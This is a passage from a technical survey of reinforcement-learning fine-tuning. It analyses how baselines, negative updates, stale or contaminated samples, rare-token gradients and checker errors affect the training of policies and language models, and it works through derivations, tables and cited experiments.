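Strong weights on high returns can also favour luck. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The safe action always returns 0.6, and the risky one returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the trainer keeps only samples with returns above 0.8, the remaining data has an average return of 1, but it contains only the risky action's lucky outcomes. A learner that imitates this data will always choose the risky action and average 0.5, less than the safe action's 0.6.

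Plain reward weights rank the two actions correctly, averaging 0.6 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble, but exponential weights can reverse that order. At a temperature of 0.1, the gamble's average weight is about 27 times the safe action's, so a learner trained on equal numbers of both would gamble 96% of the time. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* warns more generally that non-linear transformations of the reward can change which policy is optimal. The sharp weights that overcome a poor majority are therefore safest when the same action reliably leads to the same return. Some randomness may be tolerable in practice. When Hong and colleagues replaced 10% of the actions in three simple control tasks with random ones, reweighting still beat uniform sampling.

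*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to 72 imbalanced datasets. In 32 of them, the robots started from a wide range of states, so a mediocre policy that happened to start close to the goal could earn a high return. Uniform sampling did worse on these datasets than on those with similar starts, and trajectory weighting lost much of its advantage. Subtracting each starting state's expected return should have corrected for luck, but the estimates of that return were inaccurate.

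Their alternative, density-ratio weighting, learns a separate weight for every step of a trajectory. The weights maximise the average reward of the reweighted data, with a penalty for departing from the original data. A second penalty applies if the total weight of steps into a state differs from the total weight of steps out of it. This penalty discourages weights that favour a rewarding state without also favouring the actions needed to reach it.

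On the datasets with varied starts, this method did better than trajectory weighting, and it also worked well when initialized with trajectory weights. On the 32 larger datasets with similar starts, it beat uniform sampling but did not beat trajectory weighting on its own. Hong and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for it, and all 72 datasets come from simulated robots.

Language models have a similar problem when questions vary in difficulty, since a mediocre answer to an easy question can get a higher reward than a good answer to a hard one. GRPO's group baseline avoids that comparison, but it brings back negative updates.

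## When punishing bad outputs makes good ones less likely

Subtracting an average from the rewards stops a learner from copying bad samples just because they are the majority, but it gives below-average outputs a negative weight. Training then makes those outputs less likely, and since probabilities sum to 1, other outputs gain the probability that these lose. Most of the gain goes to whichever outputs were already most likely. If a wrong answer was already the most likely, punishing a different wrong answer can make the right one less likely, even when every reward is correct.

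### Where the lost probability goes

In a softmax policy, a negative update of size ε on a wrong answer w changes the scores as follows:

score of w: −ε (1 − π(w))

score of any other answer k: +ε π(k)

When training punishes one answer, the score of every other answer rises in proportion to its own current probability. The score of an answer with probability 0.9 rises ninety times as much as that of an answer with probability 0.01, whether or not either is correct. A language model chooses each token with a softmax, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for token scores.

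A higher score doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because only the differences between scores matter. The log-probability of the right answer g changes by its own score change minus the average score change under π. That average is ε(Σπ² − π(w)), where Σπ² is the sum of all the squared probabilities, so for small ε

Δ log π(g) ≈ ε (π(g) + π(w) − Σπ²)

Punishing w therefore lowers π(g) whenever π(g) + π(w) is less than Σπ², the chance that two independent samples from the learner are the same. This chance is close to 1 when one answer has nearly all the probability and small when the probability is spread over many answers.

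Σπ² cannot exceed the largest single probability. So if the right answer is already the learner's most probable one, punishing any wrong answer makes the right answer more likely, which fits Osband's remark about learners close to the optimum. Punishing a wrong answer can make the right one less likely only on questions that the learner usually gets wrong.

On a hard question, a learner might give the right answer 1% of the time, a wrong favourite 90%, a wrong runner-up 8% and a rare error 1%, so Σπ² is 0.8166. The table shows how punishing each wrong answer changes the probability of the right one.

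| Punished answer | Probability π | Change in log π(g) per unit of ε | Change × π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.90 | +0.093 | +0.084 |
| Runner-up | 0.08 | −0.727 | −0.058 |
| Rare error | 0.01 | −0.797 | −0.008 |

A push of size 0.1 against the rare error lowers the right answer's probability by about 8%, and only the model's favourite answer becomes more likely. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration of probability on the favourite the squeezing effect.

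The last column shows why the effect does no systematic harm when the learner trains on its own fresh samples. Punishing the favourite helps the right answer only slightly but happens in 90% of samples, while punishing one of the other two hurts it much more but happens in only 9%. The column adds up to +0.018, so on average punishment helps the right answer, by exactly the amount the true gradient of expected reward would produce. This balance depends on the learner's own sampling rates, so an outside source that supplies extra rare errors upsets it.

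### A tipping point

Now suppose that a faulty source replaces a share ρ of the samples, and that it always gives the rare error. The checker still gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to everything else. With a baseline b, the expected update changes log π(g) in proportion to

0.018 (1 − ρ) − 0.797 b ρ

The first term comes from the learner's own samples and does not depend on the baseline b. The second comes from the contamination and grows with b, because each rare error has an advantage of −b. Setting the expression to zero gives the contamination rate above which training makes the right answer less likely.

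| Baseline | Right answer becomes less likely above |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| Average reward in the data, 0.01 (1 − ρ) | never |
| Learner's own average reward, 0.01 | 69% contamination |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 4% |

A trainer that sets the baseline by averaging reward over all questions would use 0.5 if the learner answered half of them correctly, even for a question with a 1% success rate. Osband also uses a baseline of 0.5 in the contaminated single-question problem.

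With that baseline, sustained 10% contamination is enough to eliminate the right answer. As the favourite gains, the learner samples the right answer less often, which weakens the only force in its favour. Once the other wrong answers have gone, the right answer can recover only if its share is above about 2.7%, and it started at 1%.

The two rows marked "never" are cases of a more general result. With rewards of 0 and 1, a single right answer and one score per answer, any baseline between zero and the average reward in the data makes the first expected step raise π(g), no matter where the samples came from. A baseline of zero only promotes the right answer. A baseline equal to the data's average raises the right answer's score and lowers the score of every wrong answer in the data. A baseline in between mixes these two updates.

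GRPO's group average estimates the second of these baselines, so for a single question it is much safer than an average over all questions. But the result covers only the first step, and it assumes a separate score for each answer. A real network shares parameters across answers, so a change that helps on one question can affect others.

Osband's handwritten-digit experiment shows how much the baseline can matter on stale data. When plain REINFORCE learned nothing, the baseline was the learner's exact expected reward for each image, which corresponds to the 0.01 row above. With a baseline of zero, the same uncorrected update did about as well as Osband's proposed gating method. Every advantage was then zero or positive, so the update never punished an output.

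### How the baseline pulls and pushes

Le Roux and colleagues give a formula that separates these forces for any rewards and any source of data. They show that the expected REINFORCE update on samples from μ lowers the loss

L(π) = C + R⁺ KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻ ‖ π) − b KL(μ ‖ π)

C is a constant. μ⁺ is the distribution of the positively rewarded outputs in the data, with each output weighted by its reward, and R⁺ is the total of those weights. μ⁻ and R⁻ are the same quantities for the negatively rewarded outputs, weighted by the absolute value of the reward. KL(p ‖ π) grows without limit as the learner's probability for any output that has nonzero probability under p approaches zero.

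The R⁺ term pulls the learner towards the good outputs, which is the imitation described for reward-weighted regression. This term has a lower bound, reached when the learner matches μ⁺ exactly. The R⁻ term pushes the learner away from the bad outputs and has no lower bound, because driving the probability of even one bad output towards zero lowers the loss without limit. Le Roux and colleagues describe this as a destructive force that drives scores towards minus infinity and eventually makes the model degenerate. Training on fresh samples avoids this because they seldom contain outputs that have become rare.

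The last term shows the baseline's effect. A positive baseline pushes the learner away from all the data, good and bad, while a negative one pulls it towards it all. On fresh samples μ equals π, so this KL divergence is at its minimum and the baseline has no effect on average.

In the tipping-point example no reward is negative, so R⁻ is zero and all the punishment comes from the baseline. At 4% contamination and a baseline of 0.5, the push away from the data has a weight of 0.5, about fifty times the 0.0096 weight of the pull towards the right answer. Most of the push cancels because 96% of the data comes from the learner itself, but the small remainder is enough to match the pull.

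The baseline also changes how much successes count relative to failures. With rewards of 1 and −1, a right answer has the weight 1 − b and a wrong one 1 + b. If 10% of the samples are right, they supply 10% of the total weight at a baseline of zero. Lowering the baseline to −0.5 raises their share to 25%, and raising it to +0.5 reduces it to under 4%. Le Roux and colleagues say that in off-policy training, changing the baseline has an effect like changing the composition of the dataset.

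A negative baseline protects against the unlimited push, but it restores the drift towards a mediocre majority.

### The baseline at which training collapses

How low the baseline has to be is the subject of Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, AsymRE, is plain REINFORCE on outside data with an adjustable baseline and no importance ratios. For a softmax policy with one score per answer, the expected update changes the score of answer a in proportion to

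μ(a) (r(a) − b) − (E_μ[r] − b) π(a)

E_μ[r] is again the average reward in the data. The first part stays the same during training on a fixed dataset. The second part depends on the learner, and its sign changes when the baseline crosses the average reward.

If the baseline is below the average reward, the second part holds back an answer's score more as the answer becomes more likely, so several answers can survive together. If the baseline is above the average, the second part instead raises the scores of likely answers more, simply because they are likely. In that case most samples have negative advantages, or a few have very large negative ones, and the excess punishment produces the redistribution effect across the whole dataset.

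Arnal and colleagues prove what the learner converges to in each case. Below the average, it reaches the same final policy from any starting point:

π*(a) = max(0, μ(a) (r(a) − b) − τ) / (E_μ[r] − b)

The constant τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the baseline equals the lowest reward, τ is zero and the formula gives the reward-weighted policy from the previous section. As the baseline rises, τ removes more of the weaker answers, and the final policy still earns at least as much reward as the sampler. When the baseline reaches the average reward, the set of surviving answers shrinks abruptly, usually to one. Above the average, which answer survives can depend on where the learner started, and the policy may earn less than the sampler.

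The multiplication example from earlier falls into the last category. Half its data came from a broken generator, so the average reward was 0.3, while the baseline stayed at 0.6. Suppose training has already eliminated the answer 92. With the same data and rewards, the outcome then depends on how often the learner gives the wrong answer, 112. If it does so more than 85% of the time, it will end up always giving 112, and if it does so less often, it will end up always giving the correct answer, 102.

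The theorem also qualifies the claim that a loss with no lower bound ruins the policy. With a baseline between the lowest reward and the average, some answers still have negative advantages, so the loss is unbounded. Training keeps lowering those answers' scores forever, but their probabilities can't fall below zero, so the policy converges. This holds when the scores are independent entries in a table. A neural network produces all the scores from the same parameters, so continuing to push down answers whose probabilities are already near zero can distort the scores of the others.

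#### Tests on bandits and language models

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theorem on a bandit problem, a repeated choice between 100 options with random average rewards between 0 and 1. The sampler's average reward was about 0.5405. Raising the baseline towards that value generally improved the result of training on fixed data, but every policy levelled off at an average reward of about 0.89 or less, although the best option averaged 0.999. The trained policy kept choosing among many options when the baseline was below the sampler's average, but settled on one once the baseline reached it.

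They then repeated the process 40 times, using each trained policy to generate the data for the next round. The policy improved every round when the baseline was below the average, but otherwise stayed stuck on the option it had picked in the first round. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just under the average, produced worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less, because each round discarded good options too early. With a very low baseline, the policy avoids this problem but learns slowly.

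The language-model experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on competition-style maths problems, with rewards of 1 and −1. The model that generated the answers received new weights only every 250 updates. For each question, the baseline was the average reward of eight answers plus an offset that varied between runs, from −0.5 to +0.3.

Training accuracy rose as the offset approached zero from below. At zero and above, accuracy collapsed on both training and test problems, and sooner with larger offsets. In a repeat with an offset of exactly zero, all seven runs collapsed, whereas an offset of −0.1, only a twentieth of the gap between the two rewards, made training more stable. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved similarly.

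The collapse happened at the theorem's boundary, but the theorem alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell. For a single question with one right answer and rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline equal to the data's average reward should lead to the right answer. Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to lost diversity. In their view, a deterministic policy can still do well on one question, but a language model needs variety to handle many. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, did fall in these runs, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as damage from scores that keep falling.

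Staleness can also upset the balance between rewards and punishments when the baseline is exactly the group average. The advantages in a group then sum to zero, so the pushes up and down should roughly cancel. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that an answer's contribution to the loss is its advantage multiplied by its average surprisal per token under the current learner. Suppose a group contains one success and one failure, with advantages of +1 and −1. If training since the answers were sampled has made the success likely, with a surprisal of 0.2, and the failure unlikely, with a surprisal of 2, the failure contributes ten times as much. The gradient, which determines the update, has a similar imbalance because it nearly vanishes for tokens with probability close to 1 and stays large for improbable ones.

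#### What a lower baseline costs

Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ to every advantage, so the update gains a term, δ log π(a), for every sample. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) treats this term as regularisation that makes the learner imitate answers from an older version of itself. Cao and colleagues likewise describe it as supervised fine-tuning towards the sampler, which keeps the learner from moving too far beyond what the data covers. In their analysis, the group average is the baseline that leaves an already optimal learner unchanged under a KL penalty. A lower baseline loses that property but keeps the learner closer to the data.

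An independent comparison suggests that the exchange isn't always worth it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tested AsymRE against GRPO on seven maths benchmarks under off-policy training. AsymRE had the higher average, 48.4% against 46.4%. It did better on grade-school problems (85.8% against 80.4%) and on a 500-problem set of mixed difficulty (79.2% against 70.2%), but worse on three sets of competition problems (58.8% against 63.3%, 22.0% against 23.1%, and 14.2% against 18.5%), possibly because a method that relies on successes has less to learn from when they are rare. The comparison used only one setting for how far to lower the baseline, so a different one might have done better on the hard problems.

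### Training on mistakes alone

The evidence so far suggests caution with negative updates, but Zhu and colleagues found that a language model can learn well from them alone. They split ordinary training on maths problems into two parts. Some runs only made correct answers more likely, while others only made wrong answers less likely.

Both methods amount to choosing a baseline. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of −1 gives wrong answers no weight, and a baseline of +1 gives right answers none. Zhu and colleagues also tested a mixture in which each right answer counts a tenth as much as a wrong one, which is equivalent, apart from an overall scale, to a baseline of about 0.82. The table shows their results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. "One attempt" is the share of test problems it solved on the first try, and "256 attempts" is the share it solved at least once in 256 tries.

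| Training | Equivalent baseline | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | −1 | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| GRPO | group average | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers only | +1 | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, right answers at a tenth | 0.82 | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training on wrong answers alone raised first-try accuracy by 12.5 points without lowering accuracy at 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone made the model's output less varied, and it solved fewer problems when given many tries. Results on two sets of competition problems were broadly similar. With a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on wrong answers matched GRPO, while training on right answers brought no improvement.

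This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, who saw training collapse as soon as the baseline reached the average reward. The successful baselines were 0.82 and 1, while the untrained Qwen model's average reward on the test problems was about 0.26. The main difference is where the samples came from. Zhu and colleagues trained on the model's own answers. They collected answers to 1,024 questions at a time and used 256 questions per update. If they used each answer only once, the data was never more than a few updates old. In the experiment where training collapsed, the data could be almost 250 updates old.

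On fresh samples, where mistakes appear as often as the model makes them, punishing bad outputs has the same average effect as rewarding good ones. Rewards of 0 and −1 differ from rewards of 1 and 0 only by a constant, and a constant doesn't change the expected update. This is why the punishments in the table for the hard question added up to the true gradient.

Zhu and colleagues also regard the redistribution effect as a benefit. They argue that punishing a wrong token moves probability to other tokens in line with what the model already believes, and a well-trained model's beliefs are often good. The update barely changes tokens that the model is nearly certain of, such as routine grammar inside a wrong answer, and it stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. Redistribution helps only if the model's second choices are good. The update stops by itself only if the samples are fresh,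 because an old batch still contains mistakes the model has stopped making. Their training also clips the importance ratio, which stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by a fifth within a batch.

They acknowledge that their experiments concentrate on Qwen models, which start with strong mathematical knowledge. They also report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, but not when training also included right answers with a small weight.

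Failures from other sources can also be useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do. It proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then using those answers as negative samples. The redistribution formula suggests why near misses might help. Punishing w is more likely to raise the probability of the right answer if π(w) is large, so a mistake the learner is prone to make is a better target than one it would never make. Le Roux and colleagues likewise got their best results with most of the weight on failures, using a method that punishes a failure less as the learner becomes less likely to produce it.

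Fresh samples don't always make negative updates safe. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, reduced training to its simplest form, which they compare to a bandit problem. A small language model answers one maths question repeatedly, and each update uses a single answer weighted by its raw reward. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from about 10% to 100% on its training question in around 200 rounds, and from about 2% to 40% on a large set of other maths problems.

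With rewards of 0 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, both the Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to learn. Their average reward on the training question stayed near −1, so they almost always got it wrong, and their accuracy on the other problems fell in nearly every run. Models trained with GRPO-style advantages still learned in the same set-up, though their results fluctuated more. Those advantages also punish wrong answers, so negative updates were not harmful in themselves.

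Contamination can't explain this failure, because the models trained on their own answers. The average update can't explain it either, because it is the same for both reward schemes. The schemes differ in the individual updates behind that average. A model that is right 10% of the time updates in one round out of ten under the first scheme, and each update makes a right answer more likely. Under the second scheme it updates in nine rounds out of ten, and each update makes one wrong answer less likely without controlling which other answers become more likely. Zhu and colleagues averaged over eight answers to each of 256 questions before each update, which could cancel many of the errors in how probability was redistributed. Hu and colleagues used only one answer per update, so there was no such averaging to reduce the error.

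## Rare failures as noise in a finite batch

Averaging over a batch reduces the errors of individual updates only if those errors point in different directions and none is much larger than the rest. Failures that the learner itself would almost never produce can break both conditions, because each has a much larger gradient than a typical success and a faulty source may produce the same failure repeatedly. Such failures can waste much of an update even when penalizing them makes the right answer more likely.

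### Why a rare failure has a large gradient

Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, one of them right. The learner gives the right answer 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the 99 wrong ones, so each wrong answer has a probability of about 0.0001. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 respectively.

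When the learner samples the right answer, the gradient ∇log π(a) has a component of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for that answer's score and almost zero for the others, so its length is 0.01. When it samples a wrong answer, the gradient has a component of nearly 1 for that answer's score and −0.99 for the right answer's, so its length is 1.41. Multiplying by the advantages gives an update of length 0.005 for a success and 0.70 for a failure, which is about 140 times as long.

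Making the wrong answer even rarer doesn't shrink its gradient. At a probability of one in a million, the gradient's length is still about 1.41. The learner would hardly ever produce such an answer, but an outside source can keep supplying it.

### Forward and sideways

Let u be the vector of length 1 that points along the true gradient ∇J. Any update g splits into two parts:

g = (g · u) u + g⊥

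The first part is parallel to the true gradient and moves the learner forward (or backward, if g · u is negative). The second part, g⊥, is perpendicular to the true gradient and moves the learner sideways. The cosine of the angle between g and ∇J is (g · u)/‖g‖, the signed length of the first part divided by the length of g. It is 1 when the update is aligned with the true gradient and 0 when the update only moves the learner sideways.

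The cosine matters most when the optimiser takes steps of a fixed length α. Osband proves in the companion paper, *Delightful Policy Gradient*, that the expected reward then rises by at least α‖∇J‖ times the average cosine, minus a term of order α². With small steps, a cosine of 0.75 gives about three-quarters of the progress of a perfectly aligned update. Real optimisers don't use fixed-length steps, but adaptive methods and gradient clipping make the gradient's direction matter more and its raw length matter less.

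In the example, each failure's update has length 0.70, with forward and sideways components of about 0.50 each. The forward component mainly raises the right answer's score. The sideways component lowers the punished answer's score relative to the other 98 wrong answers. Since all wrong answers earn the same reward, moving probability among them doesn't change the expected reward to first order, and the sideways component only uses up step length.

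### Two versions of the claim

The first version of Osband's paper on distributed friction, from March 2026, made a much stronger claim about contamination. According to that version, the cosine between the expected policy gradient and the true gradient is of order δ/ρ, where δ is the learner's error rate and ρ the contamination rate, so the alignment falls to zero as the learner's errors disappear. In the example, at 10% contamination, δ/ρ is 0.1. If the claim were right, larger batches could not help, because the average update would be nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

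The proof relies on the claim that a wrong answer's gradient has almost no component along ∇J, but in the example that component is −0.995. The dot product of the two vectors is small, about −0.0099, because ∇J is itself short when the learner is nearly perfect. Its length is 0.00995, and dividing the dot product by that length gives the component. The proof treats the component as being of order δ, or 0.01, so it is wrong by a factor of about 100. Dividing the component by the length of the wrong answer's own gradient, 1.41, gives a cosine of −0.71. A negative update reverses the sign, so the update that punishes a rare wrong answer has a cosine of +0.71 with the true gradient and lies at 45 degrees to it.

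This figure depends on how the learner's remaining 1% of probability is spread over the wrong answers. If all of it is on the answer being punished, the cosine is exactly 1. If all of it is on a different wrong answer, the cosine is about 0.5, the lowest possible value for a nearly perfect learner on a single question.

The March version also applied its bound to exact importance weighting. The expected update under that method is the true gradient, so the cosine between them is 1 at any contamination rate. This alone shows that the bound couldn't hold as stated.

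The later revision drops the claim and says that "the population direction need not collapse". Its new proposition concerns only the average squared length of the failures' sideways parts. For REINFORCE, contamination's share of this quantity doesn't vanish as the learner improves, provided the source spreads its samples over at least two wrong answers. In the example, where the source picks answers uniformly at random, contaminated samples contribute eleven times as much to it as the learner's own mistakes. Osband proposes a gate that makes the contaminated share vanish.

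The revised claim is correct, but its implications for learning are limited. Contaminated failures also have large forward parts, so a batch can have much more sideways noise and still be better aligned overall.

### A batch of 100 samples

The table shows how the two parts add up for the same learner when ten samples in a batch of 100 come from a faulty source. It gives the average cosine between the batch's REINFORCE update and the true gradient for two kinds of faulty source and for a clean batch.

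| Source of the samples | Cosine, batch of 100 | Cosine, batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All from the learner | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10% from answers picked uniformly at random | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10% from a source that always gives the same wrong answer | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Uniform contamination makes the update slightly better aligned than clean data does. A clean batch contains one failure on average. That failure's update has a forward part and a sideways part, each about as long as the updates from all 99 successes combined, and nothing cancels the sideways part. A batch with one failure therefore has a cosine of 0.89. About 37% of clean batches contain no failures and are perfectly aligned, which raises the average to 0.94. Osband saw the same effect in a clean simulation with 100 options and batches of 100. Late in training, the misalignment of the ordinary policy gradient started to grow again,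 because wrong choices had become rare but each one still moved the update far sideways.

With uniform contamination, the batch has about eleven failures, usually on different wrong answers. Their forward parts point the same way and add up to about 5.4. Their sideways parts point in different directions and partly cancel, leaving about 1.6. These failures make up 11% of the batch but account for 92% of its forward movement. The whole update is about six times as long as the true gradient, so with a fixed learning rate the learner would at first improve faster than on clean data.

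A source that repeats one wrong answer prevents this cancellation. The sideways parts of ten identical failures add up to 5, nearly as much as the total forward movement. A larger batch doesn't help, because the repeated answer takes up the same share of it. By the definitions used earlier, this is a bias rather than noise. With uniform contamination, the expected direction is exactly right. A lemma in Osband's companion paper shows that when the learner spreads its errors evenly, punishing every wrong answer with equal frequency gives a multiple of the true gradient.

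Neither case is serious for this learner, which still improves in both. With small steps of fixed length, uniform contamination removes about 4% of the possible progress, less than the noise in a clean batch does, and the repeated answer removes about 24%. The much worse outcomes in the previous section, where punishment made the right answer less likely, came from questions that the learner usually got wrong.

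### What shared parameters can add

Sideways movement is harmless in the example because there is only one question and every answer has its own score. In a network with shared parameters, a step that is sideways on one question can lower the expected reward on another. Suppose a faulty source keeps answering 92 to "What is 17 × 6?", and the network has a parameter that, when raised, makes 92 a more likely answer to any multiplication question. Punishing 92 lowers that parameter. This has little effect on 17 × 6, since the learner seldom answered 92 anyway, but it lowers the expected reward on 23 × 4, where 92 is the right answer.

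The end-of-response marker is a real example of a token whose punishment has wide effects, because every finished response contains it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a language model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Dividing GRPO's advantages by their standard deviation made responses longer, although the reward did not favor length. The researchers then trained once with only the positive advantages and once with only the negative ones, and response length grew quickly only with the negative ones. They argue that punishing a wrong response lowers the probability of every token in it, including the end marker, so the model learns to keep writing.

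### Rare tokens in language-model training

A language model makes one choice per token, and a single update can average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, examined how these tokens compete. For a token with probability π and update weight w, which is usually close to its advantage, they prove that the gradient with respect to the model's output scores has a length between

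|w| √(N/(N−1)) (1 − π) and |w| √2 (1 − π)

where N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A token with a probability of 0.1 therefore has a gradient at least 60 times as long as one with a probability of 0.99 and the same weight. The success and the failure in the 100-answer example lie at or close to the two ends of this range.

The bounds extend to every layer of the network when multiplied by constants for how much each layer can stretch or shrink a gradient. Over dozens of layers, the product of these constants could make the bounds very loose, so the theory alone doesn't establish that rare tokens dominate a real model. Measurements from GRPO training of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model are better evidence, because they show that the gradient over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − π.

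The training task was Knights and Knaves, a family of logic puzzles in which the solver works out from the characters' statements who always tells the truth (a knight) and who always lies (a knave). Yang and colleagues divided the tokens in ten random batches into four groups by probability and tested single updates that each used only one group. An update from tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the whole model in much the same way as the full update did. It even changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than an update using only those tokens did, a kind of spill-over that can't appear in an example with separate scores.

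The spill-over also often went in the wrong direction. Tokens with a positive advantage should all become more likely, but among those with a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half did after the full update. The statistic ignores the size of each change, and a token that is already nearly certain has little room to rise, so the loss may be smaller than the proportion suggests.

#### Reducing the imbalance

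Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, advantage reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability and α is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, the setting for the puzzles, a nearly certain token keeps almost its full weight and a very rare one keeps about 70%. The second, Lopti, splits each batch's tokens at a probability of 0.5 and updates on the rarer ones first. If this lowers the probability of a common token with a positive advantage, that token's gradient grows, so the second update corrects it more strongly. Lopti takes more computation because it updates twice.

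On a three-billion-parameter model, reweighting improved on plain GRPO by 35.9% on the logic puzzles, Lopti by 38.5%, and both together by 46.2%. The gains were large only on puzzles with many inhabitants. Gains on maths problems were far smaller. Plain GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 27.7% to 39.0% with one training set and 39.8% with another. The averages were 40.0% and 41.1% with reweighting, and 39.6% and 40.7% with Lopti. Combining the two gave no further gain. All the experiments used the same random seed, so differences of about one point could be chance.

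The ablations support the view that the tokens interfere with each other. Reversing Lopti's order to update on common tokens first gave worse results than plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch. Leaving out the common tokens also made results considerably worse, so their small gradients matter. But the remedies were sensitive to their settings. On the puzzles, values of α outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than no reweighting, and maths needed 0.1.

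These results come from ordinary training on the model's own answers, so they show that rare tokens dominate updates even without contamination. Stale or faulty sources would probably add more such tokens, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that. Their reweighting also ignores the sign of the advantage, so it weakens rare successes along with rare failures.

#### Is the rare token itself the problem?

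Later papers agree that rare tokens have large effects but disagree about whether to suppress them. *BAPO* (2025) warns that gradients may explode when improbable tokens with negative advantages accumulate, as their log-probabilities head towards minus infinity. The loss does grow without limit, but by the bound above, a single token's gradient with respect to the scores can't exceed √2 times its weight. An explosion would therefore need many tokens whose gradients point in similar directions, or layers that amplify the gradient. *BAPO* argues that failures contribute a disproportionate number of tokens, because models write longer responses to hard questions, which they more often get wrong.

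Selecting tokens by the model's entropy at each position gives results that seem at first to conflict with Yang's. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained on only the 20% of tokens at the highest-entropy positions. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, dropping the other 80% made training more stable and raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition by 7.73 points. Large gradients are common at high-entropy positions, and *GMTS* (2026) derives a direct link between entropy and gradient size. If large gradients were harmful in themselves, training only on these positions should have made the results worse.

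But an improbable token at a high-entropy position is different from one at a position where the model was nearly certain. At a high-entropy position, the model spreads probability over several alternatives, and most tokens are improbable. The failures in the 100-answer example occur where the model was nearly certain, so a rule that keeps only high-entropy positions would discard them. This may explain part of the difference, although the models and tasks also differed.

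*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports stronger evidence against suppression. More aggressive clipping removed the negative updates on tokens whose probabilities had diverged most from the sampler's, but training still collapsed. According to the paper, punishing improbable tokens lowers the model's entropy, and restricting those updates lets entropy rise until training fails. This fits the redistribution effect, in which punishing a rare answer moves probability to the most likely one. That concentration is useful on a question the model usually gets right, so some of what looks like noise may be keeping the model's outputs coherent. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also argues for keeping improbable tokens, but because they help the model explore. Its method removes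 only the tokens presumed to be noise, which worked better than controlling entropy indiscriminately.

With off-policy data, the damage may come from the tokens that follow a rare failure. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that tokens with negative advantages and very low importance ratios, which the learner was much less likely to produce than the sampler, were an early warning sign of training collapse. An ablation suggested that these tokens mostly triggered the harm and did little of it directly. GRPO multiplies each token's update by its importance ratio, so a token with a tiny ratio hardly contributes. The tokens after it can have ordinary ratios and full-sized updates, even though they continue a text that the learner would no longer write. Plain REINFORCE doesn't multiply by the ratio, so both the rare token, which has a large gradient, and the tokens after it contribute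 in full.

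## When bad outputs are also graded wrongly

Real checkers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Wrong answers are accepted more often when a dataset is full of bad outputs, because the checker grades many more of them.

### How a bad majority multiplies grading errors

Suppose a checker accepts every good output but also 20% of bad ones. If half of 1,000 samples are bad, the checker accepts 500 good ones and 100 bad ones, so 17% of the rewarded samples are bad. If 900 are bad, the same checker accepts 100 good ones and 180 bad ones, and the bad share rises to 64%.

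In general, let d be the share of bad samples in the data. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of bad samples that pass, and m the false-negative rate, the share of good samples that fail. The bad share of the rewarded samples is then

d f / (d f + (1 − d)(1 − m))

The denominator is the overall pass rate, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives in an equivalent form. The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

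bad to good among rewarded samples = d/(1 − d) × f/(1 − m)

The first factor depends only on the data, and the second only on the checker. Raising the share of bad data from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine.

The table applies the formula to two invented checkers and two real ones. The real checkers' error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), which surveys 58 studies.

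| Checker | False positives | False negatives | Bad share of rewarded samples, 50% bad data | 90% bad data | 99% bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, lenient | 20% | 0% | 17% | 64% | 95% |
| Invented, strict | 1% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 29% | 78% | 98% |
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Grading errors matter most for methods that imitate whatever passes. In the earlier example of reward-weighted regression on data with only 10% good answers, accurate rewards of 0 and 1 made the bad samples harmless. If the checker instead passed 20% of bad answers, the fitted learner would give a good answer only 36% of the time. To do no worse than its original 50%, the learner would need a checker that passed at most 11% of bad answers.

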